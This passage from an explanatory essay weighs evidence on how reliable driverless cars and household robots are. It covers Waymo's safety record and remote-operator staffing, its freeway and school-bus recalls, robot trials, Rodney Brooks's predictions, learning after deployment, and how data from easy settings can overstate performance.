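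Waymo has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. American drivers have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have only three or four over the distance Waymo has covered, and fewer on slow city streets.

### How much people help the cars

When a driverless car can't work out what to do, it can ask a remote worker for advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies it covered refused to disclose how often this happens. The workers usually answer questions or suggest a route, and the car's software still does the driving.

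Waymo's staffing figures put an upper limit on how much remote help its cars receive per ride. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which were providing more than 400,000 rides a week. That staffing level amounts to 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride even if the workers never paused between requests. The cars therefore do nearly all the driving themselves, although a few seconds of advice could still get a car through a situation it couldn't have handled alone.

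Remote workers can also cause errors. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### Where the cars still fail

Roadworks have been a persistent problem for Waymo's robotaxis. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that they entered closed freeway lanes 11 times after 1 October 2026. Three of these incidents happened on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed where its cars could drive so that they would avoid such closures. The company had already recalled about 3,900 cars in June over similar behaviour. Cones and temporary barriers can make the road differ from the detailed map that the cars rely on.

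California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a second recall, over how the cars respond to police directing traffic by hand. In one case, a car followed an officer's directions, something then temporarily blocked the officer from view, and the car was in a collision. Regulators are also investigating cases in which the cars passed stopped school buses, most of which happened after Waymo installed an update meant to prevent this.

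The cars that entered closed lanes didn't hit anyone, so these failures don't appear in the crash figures. They don't outweigh the safety record either. Human drivers also go past cones and misunderstand police officers, and nobody seems to know how often. But a person who had driven into one set of roadworks would probably recognise the next, even with the cones arranged differently. The cars' repeated mistakes look more like KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, which continued in new forms after each round of extra training.

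### Robots in factories and homes

Unlike a driverless car, which mostly has to avoid touching things, a household robot has to handle them constantly. To fetch a mug from behind a cereal box, it has to find the mug, grip it firmly enough not to drop it, and detect if it starts to slip.

Factories make work easier for robots by having the same objects arrive in the same place. Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over about 1,250 hours. This is good evidence that the hardware can withstand regular work. It is much weaker evidence of robustness in Chollet's sense, and weaker still of generality, because the robots did one task at a station prepared for them.

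Robots in homes have to handle much more variety. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a model on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing household tasks in roughly 100 homes, and on a much larger amount of other data, including images and text from the web. Robots using the model could clean kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. They still made mistakes, but this was progress, because household robots had usually needed training in the room where they would work.

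Robots have performed worse in independent trials than in companies' videos. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of an earlier Physical Intelligence model in their own laboratory, and on average it got less than halfway through its tasks. In October 2025 the journalist Joanna Stern tried NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid robot from the company 1X. It took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, while a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it.

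These trials are more than a year old, and the software has improved. On RoboDojo Sim, a simulated test of robot control, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and a simulation may leave out difficulties found in real kitchens, such as wet mug handles. The score is therefore weak evidence of how a robot would perform in an unfamiliar home.

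### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, whose robot Herbert collected drink cans in the 1980s, is among the best-known sceptics about household robots. In January 2018 he published a long list of predictions with dates, and he has scored them himself every January since.

He was right that driverless cars would spread much more slowly than the industry promised. But he also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo appears to have offered this years earlier, unless the help it gets from remote workers disqualifies it.

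Brooks predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, would not exist even as a laboratory demonstration before 2026, or as an affordable product before 2035. In his latest scorecard, from January 2026, he added that robots in practical use would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036. His main reason is that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, while companies have been training robots largely on video, which does not record touch.

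Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, is much more optimistic. He told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that five years was a reasonable median estimate for when robots could run a household by themselves. He expects progress to speed up once robots are useful enough for people to buy, because each one will collect data as it works.

That is plausible, and something similar has helped driverless cars. But a robot must be fairly reliable before many people will let it handle their dishes, and Levine's company benefits if people believe him. Brooks's argument about touch is a good reason to doubt that video alone will be enough, but a weaker reason to expect failure until 2036, since engineers can add touch sensors and people can do some jobs without much feeling in their fingers.

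### Learning after deployment

In 2018, Brooks predicted that no AI system would have an "ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse before 2030. He meant that a mouse's experience today changes how it behaves tomorrow, whereas AI systems started each day the same.

This is still largely true of a language model's parameters, which normally don't change while people are using it. The model can learn from information it receives during a task, as the results on ARC-AGI-3 showed, but that learning is lost when the task ends. Developers have two main ways to preserve it. An agent can write notes or memory files and read them later, or the developers can collect records of its work and use them to train the next version.

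Notes work well for facts and instructions, such as a client's preferred file format, but less well for skills. Patel has compared the method to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play once, writing down what went wrong, and giving the notes to a second student who has never played. The comparison is a little harsh, since a language model begins with much of the relevant skill, but it explains why an agent may repeat a mistake that it has described accurately in its own notes.

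Retraining can change a system's skills, but people have to decide what the training includes and when to do it. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence described a method in which robots practise a task, people correct some of their mistakes, and the company trains the model on the results. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled how much the robots completed in a given time and roughly halved their failures.

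Animals can learn new things without an engineer. When a honeybee learns to associate a smell with sugar, its brain changes while the bee goes on foraging. If developers train a neural network only on something new, it often gets worse at tasks it had already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They can reduce this by mixing old examples in with the new ones, but then they have to store the old examples and train on them again.

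One large advantage of machines is that developers can copy what one has learned to all the others, whereas a bee cannot pass its experience to 4,488 other bees overnight. However, copying also spreads mistakes, and an update may not fix the problem, as happened with the school-bus violations. When engineers find the cause of a failure and rewrite the software, the engineers have done much of the learning, as Bar-Hillel said of Greenblatt and his chess program.

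### Why the choice of setting matters

Large amounts of field data can reveal rare failures that a demonstration would miss, so Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles are much better evidence of reliability than any robot video. If a robot completes a task ten times without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, because a robot with that failure rate would get through ten attempts about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). Even a 1% failure rate would matter in a home, where a robot doing 50 small jobs a day would fail about once every two days.

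Even a huge amount of data covers only the conditions in which people chose to use the system. Suppose a machine succeeds 99% of the time in easy settings and 60% in hard ones. If its operator keeps it in easy settings 98% of the time, its overall success rate will be about 98%. If 30% of the settings were hard, the rate would be about 87%. More data from the first mix of settings would make the 98% estimate more precise but no closer to 87%.

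Using AI systems in easy settings is sensible when failures can kill people, but their record there is a poor guide to how they would perform elsewhere. Waymo's safety comparison excludes freeways, and its cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The cities in the comparison also get little snow, unlike Denver, where Waymo began carrying passengers in September 2026.
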